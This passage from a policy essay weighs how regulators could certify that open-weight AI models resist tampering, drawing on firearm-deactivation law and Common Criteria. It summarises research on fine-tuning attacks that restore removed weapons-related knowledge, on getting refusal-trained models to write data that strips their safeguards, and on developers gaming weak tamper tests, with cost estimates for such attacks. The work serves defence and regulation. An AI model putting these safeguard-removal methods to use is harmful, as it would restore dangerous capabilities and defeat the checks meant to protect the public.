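| 0 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
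| 400 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 |
| Area ÷ 400 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Models A and B finish in the same state, but A scores much higher because it resisted tampering for longer. C never becomes dangerous but still comes last, because it was useless from the start. The measure is sensible for comparing defences, but a certifier could not use it to pass or fail a model. A has the best score, yet by step 400 it answers 70 percent of the dangerous questions correctly, so it would fail any reasonable acceptance condition with a budget of 400 steps.

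Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven real models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, came first with a score of 0.358. The best of three defended Llama models scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended one. That lead is too small to mean much, because changing the number of examples in each training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions.

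TAR came last, with 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the paper's discussion. Its safety score averaged 0.917, which means it answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the model presumably often gave no valid answer. Hossain and colleagues saw the same problem on MMLU-Pro, where the TAR model left out the required letter in 22 percent of its responses. A tester should count such responses separately, because a model that answers in the wrong form may still contain the relevant knowledge.

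### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer because a thorough test needs many runs, but larger models are a greater concern. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's dangerous capability increases after its safeguards are removed, a difference the paper calls the safety gap. It tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

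Their estimate of dangerous capability is the share of WMDP questions a model answers correctly, multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complies with. In the Llama family, biology accuracy rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5 percent with the safeguards and rose as high as 95 percent without them. At 95 percent compliance, the estimate would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards, it stayed below 0.05 for most models of any size, so removing them raised the estimate more in larger models. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

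A test of the guarded model would therefore have missed the growth in risk. The study's only safeguard was refusal training, so the result does not show that removed capabilities are easier to restore in larger models. But it does suggest that a certifier should test the full-size model rather than a smaller one from the same family.

Fine-tuning also worsened the Llama models' answers to harmless open-ended questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The multiple-choice scores did not show this loss, which is another reason to test in several formats.

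### Proxy questions and real tasks

Ideally, a tester would give the model realistic dangerous tasks and have experts judge the results. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such public test and thought publishing one could be a security risk. They instead multiplied accuracy on WMDP's harmless questions by compliance, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions.

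The WMDP biology questions cover background knowledge such as laboratory techniques and viral genetics. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks this background. But a model can sometimes pick the right option from clues in the wording, so O'Brien and colleagues made versions of the test that reduce such shortcuts. These versions still test separate facts, not whether a model can help someone through the many steps of making a weapon or carrying out an attack, including when a step goes wrong.

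A proxy test can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to do the real task. The model might know the facts but be unable to connect them, or it might do badly on the questions but still help someone who supplies the right documents. Nobody appears to have measured how closely recovery on a proxy test follows recovery on the real task. Until someone does, a certificate should name the test the model passed and avoid broader claims such as "cannot assist with biological weapons".

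### Training to the test

A gunsmith who follows the EU's published specification has done what the law requires, because the listed operations are themselves the safeguard. A developer who trains a model to withstand a published list of attacks may have achieved much less. Casper and colleagues warn that weak tests encourage developers to game them with superficial safeguards.

To improve two defences, Hossain and colleagues tuned them against a weakened attack, which was short and used little harmful data. One defence, Booster, then cut the attacked Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still left a score of at least 0.82. A developer who submitted the tuned model to a certifier using only the weak attack could have received an excellent result.

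Published figures may overstate how well defences resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred training steps. Some of the difference probably comes from attackers adapting to the particular defence, which a test with a fixed list of attacks does not allow.

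Keeping the whole test secret would prevent this, but developers could not then check a failure or learn from it. There is also a good argument for publishing attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues note in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) that a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems led to stronger defences, and they hope for the same with open-weight models.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of attack, the budget, the controls and the pass mark, but keep the exact questions and some of the attack data private. The testers should also be free to design new attacks after studying the model. Yang and Yeung kept one set of questions sealed and used it only once, for their final check. A certifier would need a fresh set for each application, since a developer reapplying after a failure would otherwise have some idea of what to train against. The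 most realistic questions about weapons would have to stay private in any case.

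## Could inspecting the weights replace attacking them?

A thorough tamper test takes hundreds of attack runs, and a pass covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A gun examiner in the EU just has to measure the altered parts against the specification. A certifier could inspect AI models in the same way if the absence of dangerous information from the weights or the training data guaranteed that an attacker would need a lot of effort to restore the capability. Rosati and colleagues argued in October 2026 that it does not guarantee this.

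The opposite view is intuitive. In a University of Oxford (2025) press release on the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues, co-author Stephen Casper said that filtering had left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even if someone tried to train it further.

### Recovery time and mutual information

Rosati and colleagues measure an attacker's effort by counting updates. In one update, fine-tuning adjusts the weights once, usually after processing a small batch of examples. For weights θ and an attack *a*, the recovery time *N* and the certificate are, in slightly changed notation,

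$$N(\theta, a) = \min\{\,t : L(\theta_t) \le L^{*}\,\}, \qquad N_{\text{cert}} \le N(\theta, a)\ \text{ for every attack } a \text{ in the family}$$

Here *L*(θₜ) is the model's average error on the dangerous task after *t* updates, and *L\** is the error at which the attacker has succeeded. *N*cert is the number of updates the model is certified to withstand. For inspection to replace a tamper test, an inspector would have to work out *N*cert from the released model without running any attacks.

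The paper considers whether measuring mutual information could replace attacking the weights. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Seeing the result of a fair coin toss gives you one bit of information about that toss and zero bits about any other. For filtering, the relevant quantity is how much the weights reveal about the harmful documents. For unlearning, it is how much the model's internal activity reveals about the right answers to dangerous questions. If the activity reveals nothing about those answers, no method of reading it can beat a guess based on how common each answer is.

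Even if the weights contain no information about a particular set of documents, they may still contain a good deal of knowledge about the subject, learned from permitted text.

### Nine updates or sixteen

The paper's simplest example is a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. Suppose the model trains on ten harmless examples, each with a target of 0, and one harmful example, whose target is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.5, each example moves the weight halfway to its target.

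If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, each of the ten harmless examples that follow halves the weight, leaving it at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The sign still shows which target the model was trained on, so both models contain exactly one bit of information about the target.

The attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example with a step size γ of 0.1, so each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the target. The error is half the square of that distance. With a threshold of 0.02, the attacker has to bring the weight within 0.2 of the target. If *L*₀ is the error before the attack, the recovery time is

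$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(L_0/L^{*})}{-2\ln(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole update.

| Position of the harmful example | Error before the attack | Result before rounding | Updates needed | Information stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.125 | 8.70 | 9 | 1 bit |
| First | 0.4995 | 15.27 | 16 | 1 bit |
| Not in the training data | 0.5 | 15.28 | 16 | 0 bits |

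The first two models hold the same information, but recovering it takes almost twice as long from one as from the other. The model that was never trained on the harmful example is no harder to attack than the one trained on it first. An inspector measuring information would rank those two models differently, even though they are equally hard to attack.

The step size matters even more. With a step size of 0.9, all three models recover in one update, so a certificate that covered every step size could guarantee only that recovery takes at least one update for each model.

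Order also affected recovery in a language model with 160 million parameters. Rosati and colleagues kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and varied when it took place. Recovery tended to be faster when that training came later. Near the end, recovery time dropped sharply for sorting news articles and dipped slightly less for a writing task. They did not measure how much information these models held, so the experiment supports an effect of order but not the claim that information stayed constant.

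### Same outputs, different speed

The one-weight models at least behave differently before the attack. But two models with identical outputs can also relearn at different speeds, because fine-tuning moves each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error, and the outputs do not reveal this sensitivity.

One simple example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. The input is +1 or −1, and the task is to return it unchanged. If *a* is 0, the output is 0 whatever *b* is, so it contains no information about the right answer. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1, a single fine-tuning update with a step size of 1 makes the model always correct. If both weights are 0, fine-tuning has no effect, because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. But even that model isn't secure, because an attacker can set both weights to 1 directly.

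The version that recovers at once is the main counterexample. It contains no information about the answers, so a guarantee based on information alone could not rule out recovery after one update. It kept the ability to use the input, and one update was enough to connect that ability to the task. Large language models presumably have many general abilities that could serve a dangerous task in the same way.

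Rosati and colleagues built 14 versions of a news classifier that had identical outputs and held no information about the right labels. Under the same attack, the fastest versions typically recovered after one update, the slowest to recover needed about 306, and six did not recover within 500. For all but one of the 14, the attacker could have removed any delay by choosing a different step size.

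In another experiment, the researchers taught a small language model to sort news articles and then used unlearning to remove two of the four topics. The edited model needed an average of 252 updates to relearn them. In one run, a change that left the outputs the same reduced the number of updates from 280 to 25. A model that had never learned to sort the articles needed only about 75, so in this experiment unlearning was a greater obstacle than never having had the skill. The comparison is imperfect because that model was also poor at the two topics the edited model had kept.

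### Retesting the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models, which let other researchers check the resistance they had reported. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the most strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of weapons-related biology, and held out 100 questions to test what the models had learned. They ran each attack three times, for 293 updates each time. They attacked each model as released and again after a change that left its outputs the same.

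| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the advantage of filtering disappeared once the researchers changed the filtered model. Slowing the unfiltered model reversed the advantage. An attacker has no reason to slow a model down, but a developer might. A model with all its hazardous knowledge intact could look resistant in a short tamper test, so testers have good reason to attack altered versions as well as the original file.

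The held-back questions are better evidence of whether a model has learned the subject, and on those the gap only narrowed, from 14.7 percentage points to 6. With three runs and 100 questions, the remaining gap could be chance or a real benefit of filtering. The paper's introduction suggests that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect", a stronger claim than these results support. A later passage limits the conclusion to these runs and this budget.

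The comparison also leaves out a faster-learning version of the unfiltered model, although Rosati and colleagues reported results for a faster-learning version of the filtered one. If the unfiltered model can also learn faster, some of filtering's advantage would return. By the paper's reasoning, a certificate has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can reach, so the fairest test would compare the fastest version of each model.

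The retest also used a different attack from the original. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, while the retest used the benchmark's own multiple-choice questions and far fewer updates. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that one kind of tampering raised their filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models judged each answer separately. They suspected that the models were learning general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The retest didn't check for this. It covered one family of attacks, one benchmark and one pair of models, so it is still unclear whether filtering's advantage would survive a longer attack on another test.

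An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to filtering. The team attacked the same filtered model with different training settings. The model had not reached 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps with one setting, but reached it in about 126 with another. With the second setting, unlearned versions of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly needed 20 to 66 steps, even though they started from lower scores. Filtering probably slowed the attack, but by much less than the tenfold advantage in the original paper, and the delay depended heavily on the training setting, which any attacker can choose.

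### Measuring resistance directly

An inspector could measure at release how hard the weights are to train, instead of inspecting the information in them, but this would not give a secure minimum either. The method in the February study was designed to make training difficult. It left a model's outputs almost unchanged but made ordinary fine-tuning break down. The same paper proved that, for a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training speed with extra work that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

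Rosati and colleagues also point out that a model's sensitivity to fine-tuning changes as the attack proceeds, so a measurement taken before release may not describe the model a hundred updates later. A real guarantee would have to limit the attacker's progress throughout the attack. The existing guarantees assume that the attacker trains the model in certain ways, but someone who downloads it can train it differently.

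### O'Brien's reassessment

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the retest as of early December 2026, and their conference paper predates it. But O'Brien, the study's joint first author, has since become more pessimistic about filtering. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) worries that the work painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

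The post does not mention Rosati and colleagues or their argument about recovery time. O'Brien worries that attackers can fine-tune a filtered model or give it the missing text. In 2025, when models seemed to offer little to someone who already had the text, O'Brien played down such attacks. O'Brien now considers that a mistake, having found that AI agents are a great help with programming even to someone who already knows how to program. A capable model might likewise do much more with a hazardous paper than the attacker could.

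This is a partial concession, because O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning the material during its original training. O'Brien does not discuss whether the measured resistance was an artefact.

### What an audit of the training data could support

A paper audit could establish that a developer applied a stated filter to a stated set of documents, which would be useful and need not be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues published their data and filtering code, and their complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. At $4 per processor-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use in their cost estimates, repeating the run would cost about $11,500. Checking a leading developer's training data would cost more, but probably still far less than training the model.

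The auditor would also need evidence that the published weights came from that data and no other. Records can be incomplete or false, as they were for the Austrian pistols sold with little or no alteration. Retraining the whole model would be the most direct check, but few certifiers could afford it. Most would probably have to rely on training logs and access to the developer's systems during training.

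With both kinds of evidence, a certificate could truthfully state that the developer had excluded named material. An attacker who wanted the model to know details found only in that material would then have to supply them. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training data could be a larger obstacle than paying for computing. The retest does not contradict this, because its attackers already had biology questions with the correct answers.

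The audit could not establish that the model contains no knowledge of the subject. A filter ranks or sorts documents and removes those on one side of a cut-off. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, remove the documents that score highest for the target subject until these make up a chosen share of the training text. Removing a larger share takes out more of the target subject, but also more of what the developer wants to keep. An auditor can confirm where the developer put the cut-off, but not whether the model could infer the missing material from the documents that remain.

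An audit also could not support a claim that recovery would take some minimum time. Certifying that information is absent is a bit like certifying that a gun has no barrel. The claim is true and easy to check, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to fit another barrel. The European specification therefore requires work meant to prevent people from replacing essential parts. No one has an equivalent for weights that an inspector could verify by reading records.

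A developer's claim to have filtered its training data may be weak evidence that a model has lost a dangerous capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned open-weight release. The company said it had removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the practice environments used in later training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, reports that the model still did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, scoring 81 percent compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

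Moonshot at least had an unfiltered version for comparison, which many developers do not provide. An auditor with access to both versions could check that the company had removed the data it said it had, and that the effect was a modest 9.5-point difference. The auditor would have to attack the model to learn how much of that difference a downloader could reverse.

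## How much effort should recovery take?

A tester could attack Moonshot's model to find out how much hacking ability a downloader could restore and with how much effort, but someone would still have to decide whether that was enough effort. No alteration to a gun or a model stops every attacker, so a standard has to state how much effort the alteration must withstand. Legislators and judges have set such tests for guns for more than 50 years, but the effort required has to be much higher for weights because anyone can copy a recovered model.

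### Ordinary tools and household tools

The European Commission wanted its 2018 deactivation specification to prevent reactivation "with the use of ordinary tools". The phrase appears in the regulation's introductory recitals without a definition of "ordinary", and it doesn't mention skill, time or money. Read literally, it means the specification would fail if a hobbyist spent a year reactivating a gun with hand tools, but not if a factory did it in ten minutes.

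Alarm guns have their own European specifications from 2019, and forensic experts have described more fully the attacker these are meant to stop. Several of the experts Jongleux and Florquin interviewed thought the specifications made conversion very complicated for anyone without heavy machinery and specialised skills. These are expert opinions, not measurements of the effort required.

Britain's *Firearms Act 1982* has a more exact test for imitation firearms. It treats an imitation as readily convertible if a person can convert it without special skill in making or adapting firearms, and without tools beyond those that people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes. The law then generally treats the imitation as a real gun, although owners have a defence if they did not know that it was convertible and had no reason to suspect it.

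An imitation firearm passes the test if converting it requires either special skill or uncommon tools. LCCSA's *R v William Bewley* (2012), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, describes an appeal in which the court ruled on this ground that a starting pistol was not prohibited. Time and money do not matter under the Act, so an imitation fails if an unskilled person could convert it with household tools, however slowly.

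The result of the British test can change even if the gun and the law stay the same. Few people had access to powerful machine tools in 1982, but anyone can now order them online. Parliament could instead ask whether the necessary tools are readily available. But almost any tool is for sale somewhere, so that test might cover nearly every imitation firearm.

### How American courts counted hours

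The 1968 American rule on guns that can be "readily" restored to automatic fire does not define "readily." In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a gun could count as readily restorable even if the work took a full working day. In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006), the Sixth Circuit compared that ruling with several others before deciding about a rifle that a gunsmith might need six hours to restore.

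| Case | What restoration would take | Readily restorable? |
|---|---|---|
| Woodlan (1976) | Two minutes | Yes |
| Catanzaro (1973) | One hour and $15 of parts | Yes |
| One TRW, Model M14 (2006) | Up to six hours | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Smith (1973) | Eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
| Seven Miscellaneous Firearms (1980) | Four to perhaps more than 30 hours, an expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000, and parts unavailable in the United States | No |

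The hours of work alone don't explain these results. Some of the museum guns in the 1980 case might have taken only four hours to restore, half as long as the gun in Smith, but the tools were expensive, the parts were unavailable, and the work could have ruined the guns or made them dangerous to the person firing them.

The Sixth Circuit drew eight factors from the earlier cases: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, the extent of the changes, and whether restoration would damage the gun. It did not say how much weight each one carries. It also held that what counts as ready restoration depends on the object. Ten hours and $500 might qualify for a car but not for a skateboard. By that reasoning, a week of work on a large AI model could count as a ready recovery.

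The evidence in the 2006 case was also uncertain about how much work restoring the rifle would take. A government examiner estimated about 45 minutes, while the owner's expert estimated four to six hours to restore it to the manufacturer's specifications. The manufacturer had assured the owner in writing that conversion was impossible without ruining the part that houses the firing mechanism. Two specialists differed by up to a factor of eight over one rifle, so estimates of the effort needed to attack a new kind of AI defence will probably differ by more.

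Judge Griffin, who dissented, thought it defied common sense to call four to six hours of an expert's work quick and easy, and warned that the majority's approach would let the meaning of "readily" keep expanding. Certifiers can reasonably take this objection seriously, because developers need to know in advance what their models must withstand. Griffin preferred a Florida court's definition, which specified an attacker instead of a number of hours by asking what a reasonably skilled worker could do with commonly available tools.

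The federal firearms agency adopted a similar list of factors in a 2022 rule on kits of gun parts that buyers finish at home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, a buyer can "readily" finish a kit if the work is reasonably quick and simple, even if it could be quicker or simpler. The US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The justices pointed to one kit that a buyer could turn into a working pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools.

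The challengers had argued that the law could never cover such kits, so one kit that it clearly covered was enough to defeat their challenge. The US Supreme Court accepted that other kits might take too much work to count. It therefore upheld the rule in general without deciding how much work is too much, or how to compare a quick job that requires an expert with a slow job that doesn't.

### Testing pistols already on sale

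Britain has recently applied its effort test to pistols that thousands of people had bought legally. Top-venting blank firers are alarm pistols with a blocked barrel, and adults could buy them without a licence unless they were readily convertible. According to the National Crime Agency, police recovered 800 converted ones between 2021 and October 2024. One investigation found that a single crime group had more than 400 converted weapons. In 2023, these pistols accounted for 64 recorded discharges, compared with 42 from guns built to be lethal.

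The agency and police chiefs commissioned tests of four Turkish brands. The testers converted the pistols with common DIY tools and no specialist skill, and fired every model with improvised ammunition like that found at crime scenes. The pistols were therefore illegal under the 1982 Act. Owners had until an amnesty ended in February 2025 to hand them in, and after that risked up to ten years in prison.

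The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) reported in *Nearly 3,000 top-venting blank firers handed during national gun amnesty* (2025) that 2,962 pistols had been surrendered, and stressed that the legislation had not changed. The authorities had tested the pistols against a rule more than 40 years old. The National Crime Agency then tested five Italian models against the same rule. Police had recovered about 70 converted pistols of those models since 2022.

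Most of the people affected had done nothing wrong. Owners handed in 1,374 of the Italian pistols in February 2026, according to the NPCC's *More than 1,300 firearms handed in during national amnesty* (2026). About 280 came from retailers or from theatre companies that used them as props. Only six of the 1,374 had been partly converted. Owners also handed in 31 of the Turkish pistols, a year after the amnesty for those pistols.

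An effort test can thus catch a product that its makers and buyers thought was harmless, and it does not require a new law. But in this case the test came only after criminals had used the Turkish pistols in at least four killings. The pistols could in principle have been tested earlier. A minister told Parliament that makers and retailers normally submitted imitation guns to government forensic scientists before selling them (Hansard, 1992), but it is unclear whether anyone had assessed the Turkish pistols this way.

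A certifier could also retest a published model whenever someone discovers an attack that takes less effort. If the model failed, the certifier could warn hosts and users. An amnesty for weights would achieve little, because a person who deletes one copy may have others.

### Safes and smart cards

The American testing company UL uses a simpler measure for burglary-resistant safes, rating them by the tools an attacker may use and the number of minutes the safe must resist. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of work with common hand and power tools, and a TRTL-60 safe must withstand an hour of attack that may also include cutting torches. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe. The European standard EN 1143-1 combines tools and time into one score, multiplying the minutes by a coefficient for the power of the tools and adding points for the tools themselves.

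A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because a burglar has to finish before a guard or the police arrive. The protection depends on the safe staying where it is, so UL expects lighter safes to be anchored. A downloaded model is more like a safe that the burglar has already taken home. Nobody will interrupt the attack, so the total resources an attacker needs matter much more than the number of minutes.

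The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, comes closer to what an AI certifier needs. Its evaluators score an attack by how long it takes and by the expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to the product and equipment it requires. In the long-used version 3.1 of the evaluation manual, an attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. An attack that requires no particular skill scores 0 for expertise, one that requires a single expert scores 6, and one that requires experts from different fields scores 8. If every practical attack scores at least 25 points in total, the product resists the highest of four grades of attacker.

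For an open-weight model, two of the five factors would usually score zero because attackers have unlimited access to the weights and can study them directly, although a developer might keep some details of the defence secret. A single expert with ordinary equipment would have to work for more than six months to reach 25 points. Most published attacks on capability removal take hours or days.

The points are conventions that evaluators agreed on, so they measure effort less directly than a bill would. For smart cards, evaluators score an attack once for working it out and again for repeating it on another card. This distinction matters a good deal for AI, because repeating an attack on a second card can still take skill and equipment, while other people can use a recovered model by downloading it.

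### What an attack on a model costs

Researchers measure attacks on models in several units, and the main ones have different weaknesses. Casper and colleagues list the variety of metrics as one reason published results are hard to compare.

| Unit | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | How much training material the attacker needs | One example may be a sentence or a long document |
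| Updates | How many times fine-tuning adjusts the weights | The attacker chooses how much text each update uses and how far it moves the weights |
| Computation | The arithmetic the attack requires | It leaves out labour and data |
| Money | Everything the attacker has to buy | Prices change, and volunteers work for nothing |
| Expertise | Who could carry out the attack | It is hard to measure, and software can replace it |
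| Access to hazardous data | Whether the attacker can find the missing material | Only the first attacker needs it |

Updates are popular because they are easy to count, but they can make a cheap attack look difficult. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of biology text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so for a model with 6.9 billion parameters the attack required about

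$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

An H100 processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in just under nine hours. At $4 an hour, the price that Maiwald and colleagues used, that would cost about $35. Sixty-four processors could do the same work in less than ten minutes for about the same price, if they shared it efficiently. This agrees with the estimate by Casper and colleagues that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One of the strongest published results for filtering therefore shows that a model withstood about $35 of computing, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would withstand an attacker who spent $350.

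The same number of updates can also cost very different amounts. On a model a hundred times larger, 10,000 updates with the same amount of text would cost about $3,500. Doubling the text in each update would double the cost without changing the number of updates. A government therefore could not tell from a certificate of resistance to 10,000 updates which attackers had been kept out.

The cost of the final run alone understates the cost of recovery, however, because attackers rarely succeed the first time. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team makes 40 attempts at $250 each ($10,000), spends $15,000 on finding and cleaning data, and pays for 250 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour ($25,000). The recovery then costs $50,000. Criminals might pay more because they can't advertise openly for experts, while an enthusiast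 might do the skilled work for free.

Data may be the largest obstacle for some attackers, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much it limits them. The answer probably depends on how the developer removed the capability. An attacker can get a refusal-trained model to write the harmful examples needed to undo its own safeguards, according to research cited in a framework by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI. The framework also cites a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Hazardous data should matter more when the model never learned the material, since the attacker then has to supply it.

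### Which attacker should the threshold assume?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The document is from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

| Tier | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use published ways around its safeguards, without changing the weights |
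| Skilled developers | Modify the model on a single machine with publicly available tools |
| Professional teams | Fully fine-tune the model and build AI agents and other systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's |

Britain's household-tools test roughly targets the first two tiers. A professional workshop may still convert a pistol that people in those tiers would find too difficult, but each additional pistol takes more parts and labour.

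Tse and colleagues point out that low-resource users do not need to modify a model themselves, because a professional team or well-resourced actor can strip its safeguards and publish the result. If the first recovery costs *C*, *n* people use it, and each of them pays *d* to download and run the model, the average cost per user is

$$c = \frac{C}{n} + d$$

In the invented example, a recovery that costs $50,000 and reaches 10,000 people costs $5 per person, plus the cost of downloading and running the model. To keep the average at $1,000, the first recovery would have to cost $10 million. In practice, one team would probably pay the full $50,000 and everyone else would pay nothing for the recovery, so a threshold has to be set high enough to deter that team.

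People already share modified models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

These examples may exaggerate the risk for weapons skills. Many people want a chatbot that never refuses, so whoever makes one can expect others to use it. A government that recovered a biological weapons capability would probably keep it secret, and a terrorist group might do the same. Hosting sites could also remove published copies. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running these models takes a lot of hardware.

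All of this reduces the number of users or makes the work harder for each one, but a certifier can't rely on it. One person can publish a restored copy for everyone else, even without wanting to hurt anyone. A researcher might do it to prove that a certificate was worthless, or a hobbyist might do it because they object to restrictions on principle. Hardware is also a weaker barrier for smaller models and for anyone who can rent computing power.

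The threshold should therefore assume at least a professional team that will publish its work, or a well-resourced actor if the capability could contribute to mass deaths. Tse and colleagues come close to this position. They want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced downstream actor could extract from it, and suggest that concern may need to start at a lower level of capability than for a closed model. Z.AI supports a strict approach even though it has a commercial interest in releasing its models.

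The obvious objection is that no current method would pass. A threshold that every model fails is a ban on releasing models that had the capability, and calling it a ban would be more honest. A ban may be the right result for severe dangers until better methods exist. For lesser dangers, a weaker threshold could still be worth having. Passing it could show, for example, that ordinary fine-tuning does not accidentally restore the capability. The certificate would then have to state that it offers no protection against a deliberate attacker.

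### Cheaper computing and borrowed skill

Even a well-chosen threshold will weaken over time. In VanDerStok, the US Supreme Court noted that in 1968 most individuals could not practically or reliably make a gun at home because the equipment, materials and designs cost too much. Reinforced polymers and 3D printing changed that. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable home-assembled guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. As the work became easier, the word "readily" came to cover more objects.

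If the cost of a recovery halves every *h* years, a certificate that starts at *C*₀ stays above a minimum *C*min for

$$t = h \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C_0}{C_{\min}}\right)\ \text{years}$$

Suppose the standard requires every recovery to cost at least $1 million, and recovery initially costs $10 million for a particular model. The certificate remains valid for about 3.3 years if costs halve every year, or about 6.6 years if they halve every two years. A model that only just passes fails almost immediately. The formula applies only if costs decline smoothly, but a newly published attack could cut the cost a hundredfold in a day.

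The skill needed to recover a capability may fall less predictably than the price of computing. An AI agent that can prepare data, run the fine-tuning and correct its own mistakes would let an ordinary user do what previously took a skilled developer. Companies that host such agents can refuse to help with an attack, but an open-weight agent will not refuse if someone has removed its refusals. If the British test were applied to models, it would therefore become stricter, since fewer attacks would require "special skill".

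The Common Criteria points show how several small changes add up. The attack here is invented, but the points come from the evaluation manual.

| Factor | Attack in 2026 | Same attack in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient user with an AI agent: 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
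| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

If this were the easiest attack, the model would resist the second-lowest grade of attacker in 2026. By 2029, with the same weights, it would not qualify for any grade. Common Criteria certificates normally expire after five years, which could be too long for a model.

Society may also become better at preventing harm. Tse and colleagues include this in their thresholds, citing measures such as checks by companies that make DNA to order. They suggest that community efforts to find threats might allow thresholds for open models to rise over time. A recovered biology capability would matter less if its user could not obtain the necessary materials. But the certifier would need evidence that such defences were improving faster than attacks were getting easier, and would have to decide before release, when that evidence may not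 exist.

### Training a model from scratch

Proud and Fram raise the possibility of training from scratch, which also means that no threshold can exceed the cost of building an equivalent model. This limit may be lower if another model with the same capability can already be downloaded.

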